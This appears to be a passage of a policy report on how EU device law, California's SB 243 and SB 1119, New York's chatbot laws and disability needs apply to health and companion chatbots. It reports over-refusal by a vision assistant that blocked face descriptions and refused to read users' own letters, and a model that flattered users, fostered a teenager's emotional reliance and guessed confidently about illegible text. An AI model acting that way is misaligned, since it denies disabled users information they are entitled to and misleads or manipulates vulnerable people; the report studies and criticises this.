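| IIb | The same, where an error could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or where faulty monitoring of vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger | An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and contacts clinicians | A wider review with audits |
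| III | Software that informs decisions where an error could cause death or irreversible harm | Image analysis that guides treatment of an acute stroke | Full audits and continuing oversight |

Rule 11 applies broadly, because much of what a health chatbot tells a patient could inform a treatment decision. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the rule puts most medical software above Class I, including most apps for patients who manage their own illness.

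A chatbot in Class IIa must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties as well as medical device law, because Class IIa is the lowest class that needs an outside review. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a self-certified Class I chatbot may avoid those duties. A chatbot that only follows fixed if-then scripts is not AI under the Act, so the Act's duties do not apply to it, whatever its device class.

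The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this link. The trade association MedTech Europe regrets in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. Device makers may still get some relief. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify which high-risk duties it can limit because device law already protects people at least as well.

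In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would loosen the link in two ways. First, it would reword Rule 11 so that more software falls into Class I, which LexBlog expects could reduce the number of devices the AI Act affects. Second, it would move device law to the part of the Act's annex that now lists machinery. A Class IIa chatbot would still count as high-risk, but the high-risk duties would no longer apply to it directly, according to Osborne Clarke. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, notes that the Commission would instead have to take those duties into account when writing detailed device rules.

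None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament was due to vote that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). After that vote, Parliament must agree a final version with the member states' governments.

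TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, objects that the committee's version reduces independent testing and adds exemptions from the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but they are right that a maker in Class I assesses its own device. On behalf of industry, COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* calls terms such as "inform" and "drive" in the proposed rule too open to interpretation. These terms will be especially hard to apply to a chatbot, which can inform a patient in one sentence and push him towards a decision in the next.

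### Four choices about answering questions

The table shows how the predictions change with four of the ten choices. In rows that don't mention stroke survivors or managing a disease, the maker offers the chatbot to the general public.

| Choice | Option | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| General or personal answers | Tells everyone that a daily walk is good for well-being | Outside device law |
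| | Gives stroke survivors the same tip to help them regain movement | Probably a device, Class I at best |
| | Judges whether a patient's own symptoms point to a stroke | Class IIa or higher |
| Role | Assistant: displays appointments or records | Outside |
| | Educator: explains what aphasia is | Outside |
| | Coach: encourages people not to smoke | Outside, unless the maker means it to help manage a disease |
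| | Clinical expert: judges whether wine is safe with a patient's stroke medication | Class IIa or higher |
| How far it directs the patient | States that a drooping face and a weak arm can be signs of a stroke | Outside |
| | Assesses reported symptoms and sends the patient to emergency care | Class IIa or higher |
| | Reads out the time for a pill from the patient's record | Outside |
| | Tells the patient that he has the time wrong | Possibly a device, and then at least Class IIa |
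| Whether it speaks first | Shows everyone the same daily tip | Low chance of being a device |
| | Warns of infections as winter approaches | Moderate chance |
| | Offers packing advice when the user mentions travel | Low to moderate chance |
| | Reminds a patient about a drug because of his known condition | High chance, and at least Class IIa if it guides treatment |
| | Predicts that a prescription is running out | High chance, and at least Class IIa if it guides treatment |

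A chatbot does not become a medical device just because it uses personal information. It can read out a patient's own record without falling under medical device law, but even a general tip about walking may count as therapy if the maker sells the chatbot for stroke recovery.

A chatbot's role depends on what it does, whatever its maker calls it. An "AI doctor" that only explains illnesses still counts as an educator under device law, although using that title could break a licensing law like Pennsylvania's. In a survey that Marsfeldt and colleagues cite, 59% of 1,055 customised health chatbots presented themselves as medical experts, and none had approval from the EU, US or Australian device regulators as of September 2024. If a chatbot has several intended roles, the riskiest role usually determines the class of the whole product.

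The difference between informing and directing can be small. Posters about strokes tell people with a drooping face to call an ambulance, and nobody regards a poster as a medical device. The chatbot's position is different because its maker built it to assess each patient's symptoms and recommend something for that patient's case. Merely encouraging people to see a doctor does not make a chatbot a medical device.

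Unprompted advice makes it look more as though the maker intends the chatbot to guide treatment, which matters mainly in borderline cases. A patient can set a phone alarm for his pills without turning the phone into a medical device, but a chatbot that works out when he needs a refill probably is one. The distinction can seem arbitrary, though the chatbot is also more likely than the alarm to be wrong.

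### Monitoring and crises

Hospitals use standard questionnaires to follow patients' recovery. A chatbot that collects the answers only for research or a health registry is outside medical device law. If the answers affect a patient's own care, the chatbot's legal class depends on what it does with them and who sees the result.

| What the chatbot does with the answers | If clinicians receive the result | If the patient receives it |
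|---|---|---|
| Passes them on without analysis | Class I | Class I |
| Calculates a standard score | Usually Class I if clinicians can check it against the answers, otherwise IIa | Usually Class IIa or higher |
| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Class IIa, or IIb where the risk is suicide or another threat to life | Possibly Class III for such risks if no clinician is involved |

The patient column is stricter because a patient may misread a score that a clinician would put in context. The FDA similarly asks whether a function is riskier when patients use it.

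Some questionnaires ask about self-harm. When patients returned them by post, weeks could pass before anyone read the answers, and nobody expected an immediate response. A chatbot can respond at once, so silence now looks like neglect. Marsfeldt and colleagues consider four designs:

| Design | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| Leave out the questions about self-harm | No device duties from this choice, but possibly negligent if the patients have a raised risk of suicide |
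| Show everyone a helpline after the question | Generally does not make the chatbot a device |
| Alert a clinician automatically | Probably Class IIb |
| Counsel the patient without a clinician | Possibly Class III |

A maker can therefore face liability for ignoring a patient's disclosure, or take on a device maker's duties by acting on it. Giving the patient a helpline number avoids both problems and is easy to do, so no provider has a good legal excuse for doing nothing. But a patient in despair has to ring the number himself, whereas an alert could bring help without his doing anything.

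Alerts also have drawbacks. Patients who know about them may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of forced treatment, and others may trigger them to be seen sooner. Asking for consent before each alert would respect the patient's choice, though it might delay help for someone too unwell to decide.

The more closely a chatbot fits its reminders to one patient's treatment, the more likely it is to be a medical device. If it pressures the patient to follow that treatment, it can also breach the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Marsfeldt and colleagues would allow a chatbot to ask whether the patient wants to do his hand exercises now or later, but they treat it as manipulation to tell him that he is failing his family by skipping them. That message is plainly manipulative, but sending it once would rarely cause the significant harm required for the ban to apply. The ban therefore restrains nudges less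 in practice than the study's examples suggest.

### What a vaguer chatbot would tell Dana

Dana's general-purpose chatbot probably stays outside EU device law. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a specialised health chatbot may also stay outside it if the provider can guarantee that the chatbot ignores what users reveal about their health. If the chatbot uses those details to shape its advice, it could be classed as a device. A provider that wanted to avoid device law would therefore be safest legally if its chatbot ignored the fact that Dana has stopped taking her medication.

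The chatbot could still warn her about withdrawal in general terms and suggest that she ring a pharmacist. That is a decent answer and much better than a refusal, but a good answer would also depend on which drug she was taking, when she stopped and whether she was in danger. A chatbot that routinely asked those questions and adapted its advice would be doing what a Class IIa device does, or perhaps something riskier.

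The incentive to be vague is partly useful. An untested model should not adjust a patient's anticoagulants, and the higher classes exist so that makers prove such functions safe first. The incentive does the most harm when the provider drops a safeguard, such as an alert that summons help, because patients can still confide in the chatbot without it. Regulators still have a reason to examine alerts, since patients and doctors may rely on one that fails.

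### The study's own advice

Marsfeldt and colleagues recommend that designers consult lawyers after settling what users need and again before testing a design. They think it can be "both strategic and ethically appropriate" to keep a chatbot a well-being product, which costs less and leaves more freedom to change the software. But the maker then gives up the trust that certification can earn from hospitals, and must avoid advice on individual treatment. This makes sense for a chatbot that explains aphasia, but less sense for one that a hospital gives to patients on anticoagulants, because they will ask for such advice, for example about drinking wine, even if the chatbot is labelled a well-being product.

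They also suggest starting in Class I and adding riskier functions later. A maker can usually update a Class I device by revising its own documentation, whereas a substantial change to a device in Class IIa or above typically needs a new review and more clinical evidence. Early patients would get a more limited chatbot, and their experience could improve the next version. But the maker doesn't have to build that version, and might leave a profitable Class I product as it is for years.

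Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that draws its answers from a controlled database, obtained certification in a higher class, Class IIb, for supporting diagnosis and treatment decisions. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative chatbot with EU certification.

Their most promising suggestion is to split the product, so that an ordinary well-being chatbot calls on a separate, certified module only when a medical function is needed. The whole system would then not have to meet that module's standard. The split could preserve the automatic alert in a crisis without making every chat about exercise part of a Class IIb device. They warn that regulators may still assess the parts together if the maker integrates them tightly or sells them as one clinical product.

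There is good reason to assess the chatbot and the module together for crises, because the uncertified chatbot would have to detect that a patient was in danger before it called the module. If it failed to, the certified alert would never run.

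## California's SB 243 and the laws that followed: a category made for companion chatbots

Device law, licensing law and the EU's AI Act impose few duties on companion chatbots, because legislators wrote them mainly with other uses in mind. California's SB 243 was written specifically for companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. By the end of 2026, California and New York had each enacted a far stricter law for children, but neither law added much protection for adults.

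### What counts as a companion chatbot

The statute's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets three conditions for an AI system to count as a companion chatbot:

1. It has a natural language interface, so people can talk or type to it in ordinary words.
2. It gives adaptive, human-like responses.
3. It is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

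Almost every modern chatbot meets the first two conditions, so the third usually decides whether the law applies. It concerns what the system can do, so a provider can't avoid it by describing its product as a work tool, and adding a memory of past conversations could bring a plain assistant under the law. The word "including" makes it unclear whether a chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship or whether that is just one way of meeting social needs. The law therefore might or might not cover a chatbot that comforts a user once and keeps no memory of the conversation.

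SB 243 exempts three kinds of product. The first is a bot that people use only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. The second is a video game character that talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is a stand-alone voice device, such as a smart speaker, that does not sustain a relationship with the user and is unlikely to provoke emotional responses.

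The game exemption is harder to qualify for than it looks. A developer who uses a general language model for a game character, such as an innkeeper, has to make sure that players cannot get the character to discuss self-harm, and players are good at getting models to go beyond their intended roles.

### Four products under the definition

| Product | Can it meet social needs? | Exemption | Likely result |
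|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes, and its maker sells it for that purpose | None | Covered |
| An innkeeper in a fantasy game | Possibly, if it remembers the player | Applies only if it cannot leave the subject of the game | Outside, unless players can confide in it |
| A shop's helpdesk bot | Hardly | Customer service | Outside |
| Dana's general-purpose chatbot | Yes, since it has been her evening companion for months | Probably none, because she doesn't use it only for productivity | Probably covered |

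The last row matters most, and lawyers cannot be sure of it. The law firm ZwillGen reads SB 243 as applying to any system capable of serving social or emotional needs, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. The law exempts a bot "used only" for purposes such as productivity. A provider might argue that it offers its chatbot for productivity and that Dana started the friendship, but it can see that many people use the chatbot for other purposes.

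California's later law for children strengthens the case that SB 243's definition includes general-purpose chatbots. The later law uses the same definition, and the legislature named it after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. If the definition excluded general-purpose chatbots, the law would not cover ChatGPT, the product that prompted it.

### What SB 243 requires

The statute calls the provider an operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Luka, which advertises Replika as an AI, may therefore not have to notify most adults. The test also doesn't account for users who are unusually easy to mislead, such as someone a chatbot has drawn into a delusion. Every operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable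 for some minors.

The duty on suicide is the strongest, and it protects adults as well as children. An operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before it may let its chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish the details on its website. SB 243 sets no minimum success rate for the protocol. An operator whose chatbot missed half of the users who expressed suicidal thoughts could still argue that it complied because it had a written protocol and a hotline number, although a court might ask whether it was really maintaining the protocol.

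The original SB 243 also required operators to tell users they knew were minors that the chatbot was AI, to remind those users at least every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These duties applied only if the operator knew the user was a minor, so an operator that never asked about age could largely avoid them.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbot made and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law does not define "evidence-based methods".

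The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because a high number might mean that the detector works well, that it reacts to every sad remark, or that the app attracts people in distress. The rate of missed dangers is harder to measure but much more informative. The FDA's advisers asked makers of therapy chatbots for that rate, but SB 243 doesn't require it.

SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum helps users whose injury is difficult to price, such as worsened depression. The law has no rule for whether a faulty chatbot's violations are counted per user, per conversation or per message, so a provider cannot easily estimate what a failure would cost.

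An earlier draft of SB 243 required audits by outside companies, but the legislature removed that requirement. On the day he signed the bill, Newsom vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He feared that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". His concern was reasonable, because no provider of a large language model could honestly promise that much about every possible conversation.

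### Adam's Law

Eleven months later Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, which brought the audits back. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". In an April letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

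Successive drafts of the bill on the website of CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, show that the legislature dropped punitive damages, a general duty to keep chatbots from posing an unreasonable risk to minors, and a requirement to send every full audit report to the attorney general.

The remaining provisions are still the most detailed law on companion chatbots in California. From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must reduce the risks it finds. The assessment must describe how the operator tested for each kind of harm. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably count as a substantial modification, so the operator would have to check for such effects before releasing it.

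An operator that admits children must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen things. Several of them are familiar from the complaints about companion apps:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing romantic interest in the child;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going;
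- praising the child out of proportion to the context;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship.

The last of these closely fits Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' testimony to the US Senate, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, but that ChatGPT had "seen it all". A filter that looks for methods of self-harm would not catch a sentence like that, so an operator would need to test for the pattern over weeks of conversation.

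By default, a child may use an operator's companion chatbots for up to one hour per session and two hours per day. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are also off by default, with some allowances for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. The law still lets the chatbot remember information needed for the child's safety, for example that the child was suicidal in an earlier conversation.

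When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text lets the operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher, by contrast, reports that operators will have to alert parents. The crisis line option makes sense for children who have no linked parent or whose parent is part of the danger.

Operators with annual revenue of at least $500 million must have their first outside audit by 2029, and another every two years. Smaller operators, which probably include most companies that specialise in companions, are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Harmed children can also sue, but for emotional harm they must prove serious emotional distress.

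Read literally, the two Californian laws will give children less protection from January to June 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and a Californian law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. The fuller rules that replace those duties start six months later. The suicide protocol will still apply to everyone during the gap.

### New York's two laws

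New York passed its law first, in 2025. Article 47 of the General Business Law took effect that November and requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Operators must also remind users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Unlike SB 243, the law covers only systems that remember users and start conversations about their feelings unprompted, so a chatbot that waits for the user to speak may fall outside it.

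On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, which applies from 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, whether or not the system can sustain a relationship, so it plainly includes general-purpose chatbots. A helpdesk bot is exempt only if it cannot answer questions on other subjects, so a shop that ran its help page on an unrestricted general-purpose model would lose the exemption.

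| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Age rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Ability to meet a user's social needs | AI notice where users would be misled, suicide protocol, annual reports from July 2027 | Break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors, until SB 1119 deletes them | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation |
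| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | The same | Risk assessment before release, fourteen behaviours to prevent, limits on time and memory, audits | Determine each user's age, or give everyone the protections for children | Prosecutors, and suits by harmed children |
| New York Article 47, in force since November 2025 | Memory of the user, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal conversation | Crisis referral, AI reminders every three hours | The same rules for all ages | Attorney general |
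| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language | None of the twelve unsafe features for minors | Check age before offering those features to anyone | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

Several of New York's bans directly concern alignment. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, behave sycophantically, make emotional appeals, encourage secrecy or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. California's law forbids only excessive flattery and requires only reasonable measures to prevent it. New York's law makes the feature itself unlawful if it produces such an output "at any point" in an interaction. No provider can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a minor, so enforcement will depend heavily on the attorney general's judgement.

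The ban on memory could make a chatbot less safe. It forbids the chatbot from using anything a user said about her health or other personal matters more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This is presumably meant to stop the chatbot from using old confidences to build intimacy. But the text has no safety exception like California's. If a 15-year-old says on Monday that he has been thinking about suicide and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot is not allowed to connect the two.

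Legislators softened the bill before Hochul signed it. The January draft published by the New York State Senate would have banned a chatbot from calling itself "I" and let injured people sue. In those suits, a chatbot that encouraged self-harm would have been presumed to have contributed to the harm. The signed law contains neither the ban nor the right to sue. Its text may change again, because New York's governor can agree to amendments after the legislature has passed a bill, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains.

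### Other states, Congress and China

By June 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Besides California and New York, it lists Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and one in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature.

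All these laws require crisis referrals and some reminder that the chatbot is an AI. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island follow New York in requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Georgia and Washington extend the crisis protocol to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend it to threats against other people.

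A bigger difference is that most of the later laws exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants and productivity tools. A provider of a general-purpose chatbot has a much better argument that its product isn't covered under that wording than under SB 243, even if some users treat the chatbot as their closest friend.

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would require disclosure and ban AI companions for minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that a year later Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI". President Donald Trump has meanwhile warned the states not to regulate AI themselves. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal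 law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. The order cannot itself repeal a state's statute. If Congress passed such a law, state rules protecting children would be more likely to survive than SB 243's duties towards adults.

China's internet regulator has addressed emotional dependence more directly. Its draft rules for human-like AI, released for comment in December 2025, would forbid providers to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to assess how dependent each user had become and intervene when the signs were serious. They would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. American laws mostly regulate particular statements and features, while the Chinese draft would make providers responsible for the user's condition.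 To comply, however, a company would have to keep a running assessment of its users' emotions, and a government in China or elsewhere might want to see that information.

### How people come to rely on a chatbot

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people find companionship with AI by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, gets a sympathetic reply and comes back with something more personal. Laws that focus on companion apps are based on the assumption that people go looking for companionship. The paper cites a nationally representative survey in which about 25% of US users said they had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such support makes up about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude.

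Their main evidence comes from an experiment conducted with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and asked at the start and the end whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
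|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The personal conversations probably caused the shift, since the groups used the same chatbot for the same length of time. Nobody had instructed the model to act as a companion. But the participants reported a preference, and people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still call a friend when something goes wrong. A month is also too short to show whether the change lasts or whether anyone ended up lonelier.

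Severe attachment appears to be much rarer. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods, so it is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

The experiment raises doubts about the three-hour reminder, the most common rule in these statutes. Each participant talked to ChatGPT for about two hours and twenty minutes over the month, so a reminder after three hours of continuous conversation would never have appeared, yet their preferences still changed. They would have seen New York's notice at the start of each conversation, but they already knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

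Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI-written replies can make people feel heard and that labelling the replies as AI weakens the effect. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI could therefore loosen an unhealthy attachment, but it could also take some comfort away from a person who has nobody else to talk to. The study tested a label on a message, not repeated notices in a long relationship, so it gives legislators little help in deciding how often to require reminders.

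Shi and colleagues would rather have the chatbot tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support. They also want limits on memory in such conversations, regular encouragement to talk to other people, and independent audits of whether heavy use is associated with declining human contact. The audits are the most promising because they would measure the harm itself. Telling users that a conversation has become emotional seems likely to embarrass them just as they open up.

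Companion chatbots also do some good. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used one credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These were self-reports, without a comparison group, but a law that drove such users away could cause harm that would never appear in a complaint.

### Objections to the new laws

Business groups object most often to the definitions. Before SB 243 passed, TechNet, a network of technology executives, called its definition too broad, StateScoop reported. The Business Council of New York State made the same complaint about an earlier version of S9051B. In its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the council argued that the bill would cover educational and research tools and "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology.

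Supporters reply that the danger justifies a broad definition. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both California bills, said of SB 243 that "the stakes are too high" to leave vulnerable users without guardrails. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Levy that New York's law was the strongest of its kind in the country. The evidence on accidental reliance also supports a broad definition, because a narrow one would miss most of the people concerned.

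However, a broad definition works best with modest duties, and New York has combined one with strict bans. A homework tutor that says "I think your second paragraph is stronger" is arguably giving a personal opinion, which is one of the twelve features. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious provider may exclude minors. California's law also gives operators a reason to do so, because those that keep children out avoid most of the law's duties. New York's bans on opinions and flattery are also more open to a free-speech challenge than a duty to test, because they govern what a chatbot says.

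Privacy is a more serious objection. An operator has to analyse intimate conversations to find suicidal users, and may have to keep records of those conversations, as the Future of Privacy Forum warns. It also has to check the age of adults to find minors. New York tries to limit the harm by requiring operators to offer at least one age check that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must also delete the information straight after the check, though users will have to trust that it does.

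The Business Council also saw a contradiction in the age rules, since the bill requires age checks but defines a covered minor as one the operator actually knows to be a minor. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the two provisions together to mean that an operator may offer the restricted features only after a permitted check has shown that the user is not a minor. The operator would therefore gain nothing by not knowing a user's age. That reading is persuasive, and it means that adults who decline to prove their age also lose those features.

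### What the statutes leave out

For adults, SB 243 requires crisis response and some disclosure. It has no rule against manipulation, so a companion chatbot may beg an adult not to leave as long as it doesn't hide that it is an AI. The law requires no testing before release, and its annual report provides only limited monitoring.

Adam's Law adds duties on manipulation, testing and change control, but only for children. New York's second law bans manipulating minors but doesn't require any particular tests, although a provider could hardly comply without running some.

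None of the four laws requires calibrated answers. California comes closest by forbidding a chatbot to diagnose or treat a child unless the FDA regulates it as a device, but this limits what the chatbot may do without making its answers more accurate. The laws also do little for equal access. Adam's Law requires safety controls that children and parents can find and understand, but it does not require a chatbot that blind or dyslexic people can use. Under these statutes, an operator may close a companion service, or change a character beyond recognition, without notifying users. Limits on time and memory protect children from dependence, but a law concerned with attachment might also have addressed the loss of a companion.

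### Dana in California and New York

SB 243 probably covers Dana's chatbot if she lives in California. She knows it is an AI, so the provider does not have to tell her so. The provider must have a suicide protocol, but asking whether it is safe to stop an antidepressant does not express suicidal thoughts, so the protocol might never start. A confident wrong answer from the chatbot about withdrawal would not violate SB 243.

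At 17 she would have had more protection. Her provider would have had to assess the risks to users like her and take steps to stop the chatbot from discouraging her from talking to a doctor. It would also have had to keep the chatbot from treating her. Explaining the risks of withdrawal is probably not treatment, but a provider worried about a penalty for each affected child might have the model refuse to discuss withdrawal at all.

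At 19, Dana may still get the restrictions meant for children. Under Adam's Law, a provider that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's settings to everyone, and may lift them only for people it actually knows to be adults. Dana could then use up her two hours on letters and forms and be locked out of the chatbot in the evening. In New York, unless she passed an age check, the chatbot could not use what she had told it in earlier sessions, so it would have to answer her question about the antidepressant as if she had never mentioned her depression.

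## Be My AI: the chatbot as assistive technology

A blind person can use a chatbot that interprets photographs to identify the contents of a tin or read a letter. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that they are beginning to use such tools instead of asking relatives. A refusal or a wrong answer is a bigger problem for these users than for a sighted person, who can look for themselves.

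Two easily confused kinds of law apply to such a chatbot. Accessibility law requires certain products and services to be usable by disabled people. For example, a bank may have to make its website work with a screen reader, which is software that reads the screen aloud. Assistive technology law defines, and helps pay for, products that extend what a disabled person can do, such as the screen reader itself.

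### The blurred faces

Be My Eyes, an app founded in Denmark, connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In March 2023 the company began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which describes a user's photo and answers questions about it. By September, 16,000 people were testing it and requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the underlying model.

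During the test, OpenAI switched off descriptions of people and blurred their faces, as The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported. The company feared its model could become a facial recognition tool. Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, described furious arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes for the change.

Be My Eyes sided with its users in a public statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It explained that without descriptions of faces, blind people could not easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company wanted the tool to describe people but was not asking for it to identify them by name. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was designing a way to describe people for Be My Eyes users without naming them.

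Descriptions of faces have since returned, except in Illinois. That state's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent. Be My Eyes says on its help page *Using Be My AI* that it believes its descriptions are lawful but blocks them in Illinois anyway, because lawsuits under the Act have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Blind people there therefore go without face descriptions because of a legal question that no court has resolved for this product.

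### When a refusal denies access

OpenAI's restriction withheld the same information from everyone, but sighted users lost almost nothing because they could see the picture. Over-refusal is usually just a nuisance, since the user can look elsewhere for the answer. A blind user alone with a photo may have no way to get the answer unless she asks another person and gives up her privacy.

OpenAI had good reasons for caution. People in a photo have not agreed to let a company analyse their faces, and a stalker could claim to be blind. Descriptions of people can also be wrong or rely on stereotypes. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of Be My AI users, found that the tool described people's gender, age and ethnicity, sometimes inaccurately. One participant was pleased to hear that her friend was East Asian, which a sighted person might have noticed at once. Another suggested that the tool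 say "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman", so that listeners could infer her age themselves.

Most of the privacy objection to describing people does not apply if the app doesn't identify them. A description gives a blind person roughly what any passer-by can see, whereas sight alone does not reveal a stranger's name. It was therefore over-refusal to block all descriptions, but not to withhold strangers' names. Friends are a harder case because sighted people recognise them without help. An app could let users register the faces of friends who consent, but the provider would then hold biometric data.

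*Cripping AI* (2026) notes that companies' guardrails can withhold information about risks in private spaces as well as about faces. It calls for policy that weighs accessibility together with privacy and the interests of bystanders.

### Errors that blind users cannot easily check

The best recent evidence on everyday use comes from a two-week diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty blind or low-vision people made 551 diary entries while using an app that the researchers built on GPT-4o and modelled on commercial ones. The app's first description of a photo contained no invented details in about 92% of cases, but it did much worse on follow-up questions.

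| Result | All 549 answerable questions | 156 questions about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained false information | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Model declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% |

The model answered only 56.6% of questions fully and correctly. Some errors were small but dangerous, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. When one participant asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, the app found none, but a friend with him could see it. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

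The app also refused requests it should have answered. It transcribed a letter about one participant's salary in full, but refused to read similar details from another's post. One participant got a description of a man by accidentally misspelling his request. Most refusals to read text happened because the model treated the content as sensitive, yet when text was illegible, it tended to guess confidently. A well-calibrated model would have read users their own letters and reported when a photo was too blurred to read.

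The study used a model from August 2024, and its participants were all experienced with such apps, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But other researchers have found the same confident guessing. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports on a 2025 study that based its tests on a survey of 106 people, most of them with visual impairments. The researchers tested 13 models on tasks that included questions that could not be answered from the image. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, said that the models repeatedly gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions.

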